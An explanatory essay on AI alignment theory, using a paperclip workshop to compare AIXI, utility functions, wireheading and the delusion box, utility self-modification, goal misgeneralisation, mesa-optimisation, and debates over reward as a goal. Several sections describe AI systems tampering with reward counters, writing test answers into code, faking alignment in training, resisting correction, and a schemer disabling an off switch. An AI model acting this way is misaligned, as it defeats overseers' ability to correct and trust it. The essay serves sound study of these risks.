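Suppose a machine has one afternoon and two options. It can make 10 paperclips, which will bring a counter on the tray to 10, or it can set the counter to 1,000,000 and make nothing. The machine has no camera, so the counter's reading is its only information about the tray.

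AIXI, Hutter's design for a universal agent, follows this rule:

choose the action *a* that maximises Σ ξ(*x* given *h*, *a*) × (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₘ)

Here *h* is the history of every action the agent has taken and every input it has received. Each *x* is a possible sequence of inputs over the next *m* steps, and *r*₁ to *r*ₘ are the rewards in that sequence. Σ adds up the results for all such sequences, assuming the agent will choose its later actions by the same rule.

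The "XI" in AIXI is the Greek letter ξ (xi), which stands for the probability of the sequence. AIXI calculates this probability by considering every program that would have produced the inputs in *h* and giving a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 20-bit program counts twice as much as a 21-bit one. No real computer could complete this calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical limit.

If the reward is the counter's reading, making paperclips is worth 10 and setting the counter is worth 1,000,000. AIXI therefore sets the counter, and would do so even if failure would leave the reading at 0, as long as it thought the chance of success was above one in 100,000. *Universal agents and utility functions*, a LessWrong post, describes AIXI as trying to raise bars on a screen without being able to connect them to any pattern in its environment.

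Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaced the rewards with a utility function:

choose the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*x* given *h*, *a*) × U(*h*, *a*, *x*)

P is again the probability of a sequence of inputs, and U assigns a number to the whole history that would result, including the agent's own actions. The agent uses its current utility function to compute U for each future it considers, and receives no reward from outside.

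The machine's choice in the workshop then depends on U. If U returns the last reading of the counter, the machine behaves just like AIXI. The designers could instead write a U that returns 0 for any history containing the command to set the counter, and the machine would make paperclips. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as the main advantage of utility functions over rewards, because a goal that depends on actions can rule out manipulating the reward signal.

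*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, another LessWrong post, objects that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside. The objection has some force. Designers can exclude the tampering they have thought of, if it shows up in the record of actions. But the record might contain only a string of bytes that the machine sent over a network, and U would have to recognise every string that ends up changing the counter.

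The designers must also score histories that break off. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to a wider class of utility functions and find that some of the agent's hypotheses predict only a finite beginning of the history. Some writers interpret the probability that a hypothesis doesn't assign to any continuation as the agent's chance of death. A utility function over complete histories doesn't by itself determine the value of such a beginning.

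Dewey also allowed for designers who don't know which utility function to write. His agent assigns a probability to each function in a pool of candidates and revises those probabilities as it makes observations. Suppose it gives 90 per cent to "the number of paperclips" and 10 per cent to "the reading on the counter". Making paperclips scores 10 under either function. Setting the counter to 1,000,000 and making no paperclips has an expected score of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000, so the agent tampers even though it is fairly sure that the paperclip function is the right one. If the designers rescale both functions so that the better option scores 1 under each, making paperclips wins by about 0.9 to 0.1. The result therefore depends on how the functions are scaled, and the agent could not learn the right scale by observing the workshop.

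Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, has the agent learn a model of its environment and then compute utility from the model. The model is the program *q* that best explains the history, once the agent has allowed for a preference for short programs. The utility of a history is

u(*h*) = Σ P(*z* given *h*, *q*) × u_q(*h*, *z*)

where each *z* is a possible course of events inside the model, including events that the agent cannot observe. The function u_q scores that course of events, and the agent then chooses its actions by their expected utility as before.

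In the workshop, the model might have one variable for the contents of the tray and another for the counter's reading. After the machine sets the counter, the model contains 0 new paperclips and a reading of 1,000,000, so the utility is 0. The table leaves out the possibility that the bending machine will jam. If there is a 20 per cent chance that it will jam after 5 paperclips, the expected utility of making paperclips is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, which is still higher than 0.

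| What the rule scores | Make 10 paperclips | Set counter to 1,000,000 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from the counter (AIXI) | 10 | 1,000,000 | Sets the counter |
| History, by its last reading | 10 | 1,000,000 | Sets the counter |
| History, with 0 for the tampering command | 10 | 0 | Makes paperclips |
| Contents of the tray in the model | 10 | 0 | Makes paperclips |

The last row assumes that the function has found the right variable in the agent's model. The agent still has to learn that model, so the designers can only supply a specification, such as a description or some pictures of paperclips, and an algorithm then matches it to something in the model. Hibbard accepts that the algorithm may find no match, in which case the agent fails or continues learning.

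"Number of paperclips" could also match the wrong thing in the machine's model. If the counter had always been correct during training, a program with a single variable for both the tray's contents and the counter's reading would be shorter than one with two variables and would explain the history equally well. "Number of paperclips" would then match that single variable, and the model would predict that setting the counter to 1,000,000 fills the tray. The machine would tamper with the counter because of this mistaken prediction, but its behaviour would look just like AIXI's from outside.

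Hibbard writes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate models will fail seriously in much simpler ways than by tampering with a reward. In his example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while drying his hair. But people would quickly notice such mistakes, whereas the model with one variable could work perfectly for years, until the machine had an opportunity to set the counter.

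### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau studied what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could control everything they observe. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of the environment. Each action has two parts, one that affects the environment and a small program for the box. The program can replace any observation before it reaches the agent. Initially, the box passes on every observation unchanged.

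An agent that maximises reward can program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the existence of such a box, and let *r̄* be the average reward it would expect without using one. Using the box is worth at least P × 1 per step. Doing without it is worth at most P × *r̄* + (1 − P) × 1, on the generous assumption that an environment with no box would pay the full reward. The first quantity exceeds the second when

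P > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

If honest work gives an average reward of 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it will do so by the time it is 91 per cent sure. The agent therefore needs more evidence when honest work is better rewarded, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become as sure as necessary.

They expect two other agents to use the box as well. The first scores 1 when its observations satisfy a goal, and prefers to reach the goal quickly. If that takes ten steps without the box and the box can fake the observations in two, the agent will use the box as long as the probability of the fake working is above 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. The second scores 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it can program the box to show it something easy to predict. An agent that seeks knowledge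 will not keep using the box, because it learns little from a program it wrote itself.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The agent can replace any observation, and nothing in the rest of the environment can read or interfere with its program for the box. It also has unlimited computing power. Nothing can destroy it, so it loses nothing by ignoring the world. Ring and Orseau present their reasoning as "statements" and "arguments" because they could not fully prove everything. According to LessWrong's entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would take control of its reward channel.

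Ring and Orseau then dropped the assumption that the agent is indestructible, and let the environment read and change its code. In one special case, the environment can replace the agent with a simple program that never uses the box to raise its reward. The reward maximiser can get full reward for as long as its code is unchanged, so the best policy for reward is also the best policy for keeping its code intact. An observer would see a machine that defends itself and might reasonably call survival its behavioural objective, although its designers only gave it a reward to maximise.

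The knowledge seeker also tries to survive, but it avoids the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. It behaves as its designers intended only if they wanted knowledge, so it would be no use to the workshop's owner, who wants paperclips. Hibbard calls its utility function very specialised.

Hibbard's agents avoid the box in two small examples. In the second, an agent observes a true-or-false variable directly and has to predict its next value. The variable is reset at random every four steps. An agent that watches it predicts three steps in four correctly and guesses the other, so it scores 0.875 on average. If the agent uses the box to overwrite its observations, it loses track of the variable and averages 0.5.

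The box would deprive this agent of information it needs. Hibbard notes that this reason to avoid the box disappears if the environment is fully predictable and the agent already has an accurate model, because further observations are then worth nothing to it. A paperclip maximiser with a function like Hibbard's might set the counter to 1,000,000 if an impressive reading led the owner to buy more wire, but it would value the false reading only as a way to get more paperclips.

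### Rewriting the evaluator

The agents in the delusion box can falsify the inputs to their utility function, but the function stays the same. Everitt and colleagues asked what happens if an agent can also replace the function. At each step, their agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step.

In one example, designers task an intelligent agent with playing chess through a text interface and reward it for legal moves and for winning. The agent then discovers a bug that lets it enter a command instead of a move and change its utility function to one that always returns 1, the maximum. It no longer has to win games and only needs to make sure nobody changes the function back.

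Whether an agent enters a command that changes its utility function depends on how it scores the future. Everitt and colleagues describe three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. "Ignorant" and "realistic" agents both score every step with their current function. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep choosing actions as it does now, whatever it changes, while the realistic agent predicts how a change would alter its later actions.

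Suppose the workshop's machine earns 0.6 points for each day's work, and each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before. Working forever is worth 0.6 + 0.54 + 0.486 + …, which adds up to 6. The machine can instead install an evaluator that always returns 1. If it did, it would still do today's work but would do nothing from tomorrow on.

| Agent | Keep the evaluator | Install the new one | What it does |
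|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May do either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps the old one |

The hedonistic agent changes its utility function to give itself the maximum score for doing nothing. The ignorant agent expects to keep working whether or not it makes the change, so it is indifferent between the two and could ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent foresees that it would stop working after the change, and it judges that outcome by its current utility function.

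Hibbard had already proved that a realistic agent would not change its utility function, provided that it modifies itself only when the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition, proving that however a realistic agent chooses between equally good options, each later version will act as well by the original utility function as the first version would have. The agent may still rewrite its code, for instance to run faster. The proof covers only situations that arise from the agent's own choices, and it assumes that the agent knows what its modifications will do.

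An agent that keeps its utility function can still falsify the function's inputs. If the function returns the reading on the counter, a realistic agent will preserve that function indefinitely and set the counter to 1,000,000. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't prevent a chess agent from altering the chessboard program to get high rewards without winning.

Keeping the original function also causes problems. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they built the agent to revise its utility function as it learns, the agent may switch off the learning, because later functions would lead it to pursue things its current function doesn't reward.

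### A paperclip maximiser that stops counting paperclips

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that the agent's changes to itself do not affect anything it observes. This rules out people inspecting the new code and treating the machine differently. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explores what could happen if people can do this.

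In one story, a paperclip maximiser starts below human intelligence and makes itself more intelligent so that it can produce more paperclips. Once it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes, and later adds human flourishing. It also makes its code easier to read so that people can check the change.

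Suppose the machine has a 5 per cent chance of surviving unchanged, and would make a million paperclips if it did. After the change it has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, but would make only 400,000 because it would spend the rest of its resources on people. The original evaluator scores these options at 50,000 and 360,000. A realistic agent would make the change, for the same reason that it refuses an evaluator that always returns 1.

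When the machine later becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it does not choose to, because its planner uses the new function, which gives that plan a low score. The old aim explains why the machine has its present utility function, but the machine no longer uses that aim to choose between plans. Anyone who knew its history and thought it was still secretly a paperclip maximiser would predict the wrong behaviour.

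Miller and colleagues give three conditions that probably cover most cases of this kind. The machine must expect to do better by its old utility function after the change, it must care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to observe at least part of its utility function. The last condition is hard to meet because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, a machine would do better to fake the change than to make it. It could also hide a program that restores the old function later. In their story, the reformed machine spends much of its computing power searching for any such program its former self might have left behind.

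A machine can change its utility function without becoming kinder. In another example, a paperclip maximiser expects to meet enemies, so it visibly adopts a strong aversion to green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, increasing the total number of paperclips, which serves its original function.

A series of changes to an AI's utility function can reverse its original aim. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a function that gives half weight to each product. They meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their shared function, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works to get rid of paperclips, although each change was an improvement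 by the function it had at the time. It could have prevented this by including in its new function a strong aversion to any later change that would be bad by the original one, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

The paper's title goes further than its argument supports. Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version holds that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak version requires only that each pair be possible in some suitable environment. Their cases count against the strong version. They agree that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it, like the one in the usual paperclip story, could keep its original goal.

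They also consider a machine that is supposed to pursue X but tampers with an internal meter of its progress towards X. They don't regard this as a change of goal, because a machine that judged the plan to tamper by X would have rejected it. In their view, people had been wrong about the goal, and the machine had been maximising the meter reading from the start.

### Diamonds and evaluations of diamonds

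Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an agent can pursue a score in this way without tampering with anything. He considers a design in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them by how many diamonds they would produce. If the designers succeed in making the actor aim for high ratings, it has a reason to look both for plans that produce many diamonds and for plans that exploit a mistake in the grader, since either kind may get a high rating.

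An actor can exploit a grader without having access to it. For example, a plan's rating could be whatever Albert Einstein would have thought of it after considering it for a while. Nobody can now interfere with Einstein's judgement, but an actor could still search for a plan that would have fooled him.

Turner compares two ways a mother might shape her child. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. Only a child shaped in the second way gains something from finding a weakness in her judgement, or in his own idea of it.

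Turner regards this as a difference in kind. If two people were obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, and both became superintelligent, he expects that both would make diamonds. He doesn't expect a superintelligent AI to do so if it aims at evaluations of diamonds. He thinks a more accurate grader would not solve the problem, because the actor would still be looking for the grader's remaining errors. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90 per cent confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

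The objection doesn't apply to planning in general or to every use of grades. A person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that feels best has graded them, but needn't be aiming at the feeling. Turner describes a child who cares about working hard and meets his friends before a maths lesson. They are talking about a video game, and he makes an excuse to leave because he predicts that the conversation will distract him in class. Predicting that he would work less well led him to look for the cause, but he never searched all possible plans for the one he would rate highest.

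One correspondent objected that the argument was too broad. A grader could give 1 to the plan of sitting on a chair and chewing gum in an exactly specified way, and 0 to every other plan. Even an unlimited search would then produce what the designers wanted. Turner agreed, and limited his claim to plans that the designers could not have specified themselves. The concession is small, because designers who could specify the plan would have little need for the search.

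Another correspondent suggested that the hard-working child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. Like the actor, he would be acting on an overrated plan. Turner accepted that the child could make this mistake, but replied that the child isn't looking for such mistakes and, if sensible, will try to avoid them. Turner also accepted that one part of a mind can mislead another, as when somebody justifies buying a gold laptop by its benefits to the economy.

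The difference in kind should therefore show in what an agent does when it learns of an error in its evaluator. Suppose the workshop's machine discovers that its evaluator gives 500 points to a tray of worthless wire offcuts. If the machine aims at the score, it will start cutting wire, but if it aims at paperclips, it will ignore the 500 points and might report the fault. It can do the latter only if it has information about what a paperclip is besides the evaluator's score, and uses that information to choose its plan.

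The workshop's machine is a realistic agent, so it won't rewire its evaluator, and it won't set the counter to a false reading if the evaluator scores the contents of the tray. But its planner picks the highest-scoring plan, so the machine will fill the tray with offcuts even if its world model describes the error perfectly.

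## How training can produce a goal other than the one it scored

Engineers stop using the training objective when training ends, so whatever directs the finished machine must be inside it. Even if they scored the machine by the number of paperclips it made, training may have given it a different goal.

### From a score to a policy

A policy is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the agent acts and the training software computes a reward. The software then works out whether a small increase in each weight would have made that action more likely, and adjusts the weights to make the action more likely, by an amount proportional to the reward.

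Two weights are enough to see what this does. Suppose an agent in a maze has to choose between a red door and a grey box, over and over, and gets a reward of 1 for the door and 0 for the box. One of its weights is for "red" and the other is for "door". The agent adds up the weights that apply to each object, and picks the red door with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where *s* is the door's total minus the box's total, which is always 0.

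Both weights start at 0, so *p* is 50 per cent. When the agent picks the door, the software adds reward × (1 − *p*) to each weight that applies to it. The first success adds 0.5 to each weight, so *s* becomes 1 and *p* rises to 73 per cent. The second adds 0.27 to each, and *p* rises to 82 per cent. When the agent picks the box, the reward is 0, so the weights don't change. Once each weight reaches about 2, the agent picks the door 98 per cent of the time.

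Nothing in this policy represents the reward. The agent sees colours and shapes, and the software uses the reward only between choices. Training also doesn't show which weight matters, because both grow by the same amount every time. If the agent then has to choose between a blue door and a red box, both score 2, so it picks at random.

The starting weights can affect which feature the agent ends up favouring. If the weight for "red" starts at 1 instead of 0, perhaps because colours are easy to see, training can end with 2.5 for "red" and 1.5 for "door". This agent also picks the red door 98 per cent of the time, but given a blue door and a red box, it picks the box 73 per cent of the time. The two agents have the same reward function and do equally well in training.

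### Blue doors and red objects

Mikulik (2019), in *Utility ≠ Reward*, describes a larger version of this problem. An agent learns to solve mazes and gets a reward for reaching the exit door, which is always red. The engineers then freeze its policy and move it to new mazes with blue exit doors and red objects lying around. Mikulik lists what might happen:

- The agent reaches the blue door as reliably as before and ignores the red objects.
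- It breaks down, twitching or walking into walls, and doesn't reach the exit.
- It goes competently to a red object in every maze and misses the exit.

The last case is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The agent that goes to doors and the agent that goes to red objects were both rewarded for reaching doors in training, so a difference in reward can't be why they now behave differently. An agent with the two-weight policy may go to the door in some mazes and to a red object in others. Researchers have since trained real agents in similar mazes.

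Mikulik separates what a system is optimised for from what it is optimising for. Manufacturers have optimised bottle caps to keep liquid in, but a bottle cap isn't optimising for anything. Natural selection optimised humans for replication, but humans mostly pursue other goals. Mikulik observes that donating sperm and eggs would be far more popular if people cared directly about replication. A trained agent could resemble a bottle cap, a human, or neither.

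He also argues that the reward function cannot be the policy's objective, because the policy chooses each action without access to the reward. This goes a little too far, since people can pursue things they will never observe, such as fame after death, and a policy could likewise contain a prediction of its reward and act on that. The argument does show that the agent would have to learn such a prediction, and that the prediction could be wrong. Some designs, such as AIXI, also give the agent its reward as an input. One reader of the essay compared this to a light in the corner of people's vision that came on whenever they did something to increase the number of their descendants. Evolution might then have produced people who cared about the light.

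A comment under the essay separates three things that people can confuse when they use the words "utility" and "reward". In humans, the first is the training objective, genetic fitness. The second is the brain's internal reward, pleasure, which roughly tracks fitness. The third is the goal a person would settle on after reflection, which might be neither. Rats will tamper with the internal reward by stimulating their own pleasure circuits if they can, but they don't try to deceive themselves about how many descendants they have, which would be tampering with the training objective. A hand-built paperclip maximiser has only a goal, with no training objective or internal reward.

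### Training that finds an optimiser

Mikulik's essay informally describes work he did with four colleagues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the full version. It defines an optimiser by how it works inside, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. The training process is itself an optimiser because it searches through possible weights, and the paper calls it the base optimiser. If training produces a system that also searches in this way, that system is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The term refers to the whole trained network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

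A network would be a mesa-optimiser if it simulated several routes through the maze and took the one that ended nearest to something red. Its learned objective, or mesa-objective, would be closeness to red things. The two-weight policy isn't a mesa-optimiser, because it only adds up numbers.

Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship between the two objectives in two lines:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

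π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π given θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, π for a policy, and E for the average over situations. The first line describes training, which picks the weights whose policy gets the best average score on the training objective. The second line describes a network that, given its weights, follows the policy that does best by its own objective, O_mesa. Because O_mesa does not appear in the first line, two networks with different learned objectives get the same score if they behave the same way in training. The second line is idealised because it assumes the network always finds the best policy for its objective.

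Whether training will produce such a network depends partly on the task. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a search would add nothing. For more varied tasks, Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* different situations, each of which needs its own policy. It can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a search procedure that contributes *x* bits in every situation, and must spread the rest over the *N* situations. Each situation then gets

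(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². With 10 situations, the best choice of *x* is 5, and the total is 1,002.5 bits per situation. Training with no search would give 1,000, so ready-made habits provide nearly all of the total. With 1,000 situations, habits alone would give only 10 bits per situation, but a search procedure that used the whole budget would give 100. Search therefore becomes more worthwhile as the environment becomes more varied.

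Among other things, the model leaves out the overlap between situations in real tasks, which lets one habit serve many of them, and the chance that training never finds a search procedure that would have worked well. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable and that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to tell whether a given network is one. Mikulik later came to think the name "mesa-optimisation" was a mistake and said he would now choose something like "learned goal-directedness". In his view, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal is worrying whether or not it runs anything like a search.

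### Goals that fit the training data

Hubinger and colleagues call a system pseudo-aligned if its learned objective agrees with the training objective on the training data but not in every situation it may meet later. They describe several ways this can happen, using robots trained to clean as examples.

| Learned objective | Why the robot does well in training | What it may do later |
|---|---|---|
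| Sweep dusty floors as often as possible | Sweeping leaves the floor clean | Scatters the dust and sweeps again |
| Get dust into the vacuum cleaner | The easiest dust to collect is on the floor | Vacuums up the soil in a plant pot |
| Reduce the amount of stuff in existence | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Stops cleaning when it learns where dirt goes |

The sweeping robot cleans floors as a side effect of pursuing its goal, while the vacuuming robot cleans them as a means to its goal. In other cases, a robot may pursue something that happens to increase both its own objective and the training objective. The robot in the last row stays useful because of a false belief, so it gets worse at its job as its world model improves. A network may also be too small to represent the training objective exactly, so it can only learn an approximation.

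Training data often fit more than one goal, as with the red doors, but the goal can remain undetermined even when the data show which one is rewarded. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that aims for light and one that aims for button presses will both press the button as often as they can. Anyone who studied the timing could see that the reward comes with the light and not with the press. The training process, however, compares agents only by what they do, and these two do the same thing.

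Proxies can also take less computation to pursue than the training objective. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip that calculation. Hubinger and colleagues expect similar pressure towards proxies in machine learning, particularly in complex environments or when designers penalise slow computation. They also think that a network may learn to pursue proxies first and become better aligned later, because it cannot use a model of how a proxy affects the training objective until it has a model of how its own actions affect the proxy.

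These reasons make proxies plausible without showing how common they would be. Designers can train against some proxies. If they put blue doors and red boxes in the training mazes, an agent that goes to red things will lose reward, and training will reduce its attraction to red. This works for every difference between the proxy and the intended goal that the designers think of and can include, but not for a system that understands the training objective and pursues it only so that training won't change its real objective. Such a system would go to the blue doors too, as long as it believed it was in training. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

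### What evolution can tell us about training

Human evolution is a standard example of a selection process producing capable optimisers that don't pursue what it selected for. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as a base optimiser that selected organisms for genetic fitness and produced human brains, which are themselves optimisers. Humans enjoy food, sex and company, all of which helped their ancestors reproduce, but they mostly don't care how common their genes are, and many decide to have no children.

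The analogy with evolution can establish little more than this. Hubinger and colleagues call it evocative but do not expect it to stand up to intense scrutiny. They point out that evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, whereas machine learning adjusts a network's weights directly. Early humans also had no way to discover genes from what they saw and heard, so a goal about genes would have required an inborn model of them. A language model can learn about reward and training from its training text, so this obstacle to acquiring the training objective as a goal is much smaller.

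*Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, adds that humans are born with very few specific goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback during their lives. The post therefore argues that the evolutionary comparison is unhelpful for explaining how individuals acquire their motives. Learning within a lifetime may be the closer parallel to reinforcement learning, and its results vary. Some people organise their lives around pleasure or a drug, while many others care about their children or their work and would refuse a drug that made them stop caring.

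### Scores without aims

Halberstadt (2021), in *The evaluation function of an AI is not its aim*, applied the distinction to GPT-3, a language model whose training scored how well it predicted the next part of a text. He asked whether a vastly better version might hack the internet and make all articles identical, so that its predictions would always be right. He at first thought it might, but then concluded that this was unlikely. Hacking would improve the model's predictions only once the model was very good at it, so training could not develop the ability and the desire to hack gradually.

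This argument is good for GPT-3 but weaker for a system that learns by acting, such as one that writes programs and gets a reward when they pass a set of tests. Such a system can get the reward immediately with a small trick, writing the expected answers straight into the program, and more ambitious tricks could build on that.

Halberstadt concluded that a superintelligence may have no goals if it is a collection of habits that scored well in the past, and that the instrumental convergence thesis would then give no reason to expect it to seek power. He added that it might well have goals, as humans do, but that those goals probably wouldn't be to maximise its evaluation function. He therefore thought it hopeless to try to solve alignment by writing an evaluation function that perfectly captures what humanity wants.

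A commenter, JBlack, agreed that evaluation functions are not goals but still considered instrumental convergence a danger, because it would apply to whatever goals a powerful system did have, and those goals would be harder to see. Halberstadt replied that humans seem to hold their evolved goals rather weakly. Most people like sex, but few would take over the world to get more of it. He suggested this might not be chance, since a selection process would tend to favour weak goals when they differ from what it selects for. JBlack answered that quite a few people have tried to take over the world, usually as a means to something else, and that they failed because no human is much more capable than all the others.

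JBlack's argument is stronger than Halberstadt's. Halberstadt's point makes it less likely that a trained system has a strong goal, and it removes one reason to fear GPT-3. But it is little reassurance about a system that does pursue goals, because selection can keep a harmful goal weak only if the harm appears during selection. If a goal would lead a system to seize power only once it was strong enough to succeed, that goal might not lower the system's score in training.

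### Reward as a reinforcer

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner goes further than Mikulik. He argues against treating reward as a description of a goal, even one the agent fails to learn. In his account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever led up to it. He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing its task to finishing the task without reward, and he does not expect reinforcement learning to produce such an agent by default.

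Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. According to Turner, the presses strengthen routines for recognising rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in the bin. The robot may eventually learn that the button causes these changes. If it then pressed the button itself, it would reinforce button-pressing and end up putting away less rubbish. A robot that by then cares about putting rubbish away has a reason to leave the button alone, much as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent has a reason to keep its evaluator.

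Mathematical results guarantee that some learning algorithms will find the policy with the most reward. One of these, value iteration, keeps a table estimating the value of every state and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead to them. If a drug on the other side of the world brings enough reward, the value eventually reaches the agent's current location and the agent sets off to get the drug. Turner replies that the guarantee depends on conditions that don't hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself, so a practical agent may never try the drug and never receive the reward that would reinforce taking it.

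Turner responds to the argument that training selects agents for high reward by saying that it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the agent gets a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He also asks why an agent early in training would think about reward any more than about the colour of the walls. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because walls change colour in varied training and an agent that went after blue ones would lose reward, whereas going after reward would never put an agent at a disadvantage.

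In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay's argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly from reward without using a learned world model to plan. The two-weight policy learned this way. The argument doesn't cover AIXI, which is designed to plan for reward.

### Why training might still favour reward-seekers

Critics of the essay replied that reward and the intended task rarely match exactly. Suppose the workshop's machine trains for 1,000 shifts, and on 50 of them a faulty counter counts wire offcuts as paperclips. A machine that aims at paperclips makes 5,000 on every shift. A machine that aims at the count does the same on 950 shifts, but on the other 50 it cuts wire and scores 6,000. Its average score is 5,050, which gives it a 1 per cent advantage in training. If it understands its situation well enough to spot such opportunities, it gains an advantage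 whenever the counter makes a mistake it can exploit. Turner's robot would be free of this pressure only if the person with the button judged every case correctly.

One reply was that the order of events matters. If the counter works well at first, the machine may come to care about paperclips and then avoid experiences that would change what it cares about. It may also never try cutting wire on a shift with the faulty counter, in which case it never gets the extra 1,000 points and training cannot reinforce the habit. These replies show that a reward-seeker isn't inevitable. They are less convincing for a long training run in which a machine tries many things and cannot keep its weights from changing.

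Language models weaken one of Turner's original arguments. He had assumed that an agent learns its task long before it learns about reward. But a language model's pretraining text usually includes a great deal about reinforcement learning, so later training may strengthen thoughts about reward that the model already has. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner accepts this and considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

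He also argues in that post that most of what people call reward hacking is different from optimising for reward. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program has found an unintended way to score well, but this doesn't show that it cares about the score or would overwrite it if it could. A commenter on the post agreed that the model o3 probably wouldn't tamper with its own reward circuit. The commenter thought that in some coding work o3 seems to want to "solve the task", but that this task is closer to what the reward measured than to what people intended, and solving it can include tampering with the tests. If later models pursued tasks of this kind whatever the consequences, they could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a pure reward optimiser.

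Part of the disagreement is about definitions. On its alignment blog, OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, an evaluation or a monitor, and its approval may be the model's final goal or only a means of protecting another objective. This definition covers much more than Turner's reward optimiser. It includes a model that reads its instructions, infers how the tests work and writes a program to suit them, even if that model would never choose reward over a finished task.

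### One behaviour, several motives

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioural selection model in December 2025. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes it in terms of "cognitive patterns", the parts of an AI's thinking that drive its actions. The hypothesis is that a pattern is more likely to still have influence after deployment if it leads to actions in training that cause the selection process to keep it.

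Several kinds of pattern can do well by this measure. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something close to it, such as reward. Schemers have some other long-term goal and try to get selected because selection will give them power to pursue that goal later. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims that happened to score well in training, such as flattering the user or writing test answers into a program.

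In the workshop, a machine with any of these patterns could make paperclips on ordinary shifts and cut wire on shifts with a faulty counter. The patterns might lead to different behaviour only after the engineers put the machine to work and connected it to the internet.

| Pattern | What it aims at | What it might do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | A high count on the counter | Finds a new way to falsify the count |
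| Schemer | Control of the wire supply in ten years | Disables the owner's off switch when it safely can |
| Kludge | Full trays, heavy trays, a pleased inspector | Carries on with its old tricks |

The off switch could matter to the fitness-seeker too, if the owner was about to correct the count. The kludge is the least worrying of the three in this respect. According to the follow-up, a system with narrow aims that training tuned to its old tasks is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. Someone who only sees the machine cut wire on faulty shifts cannot tell which of the three machines they have.

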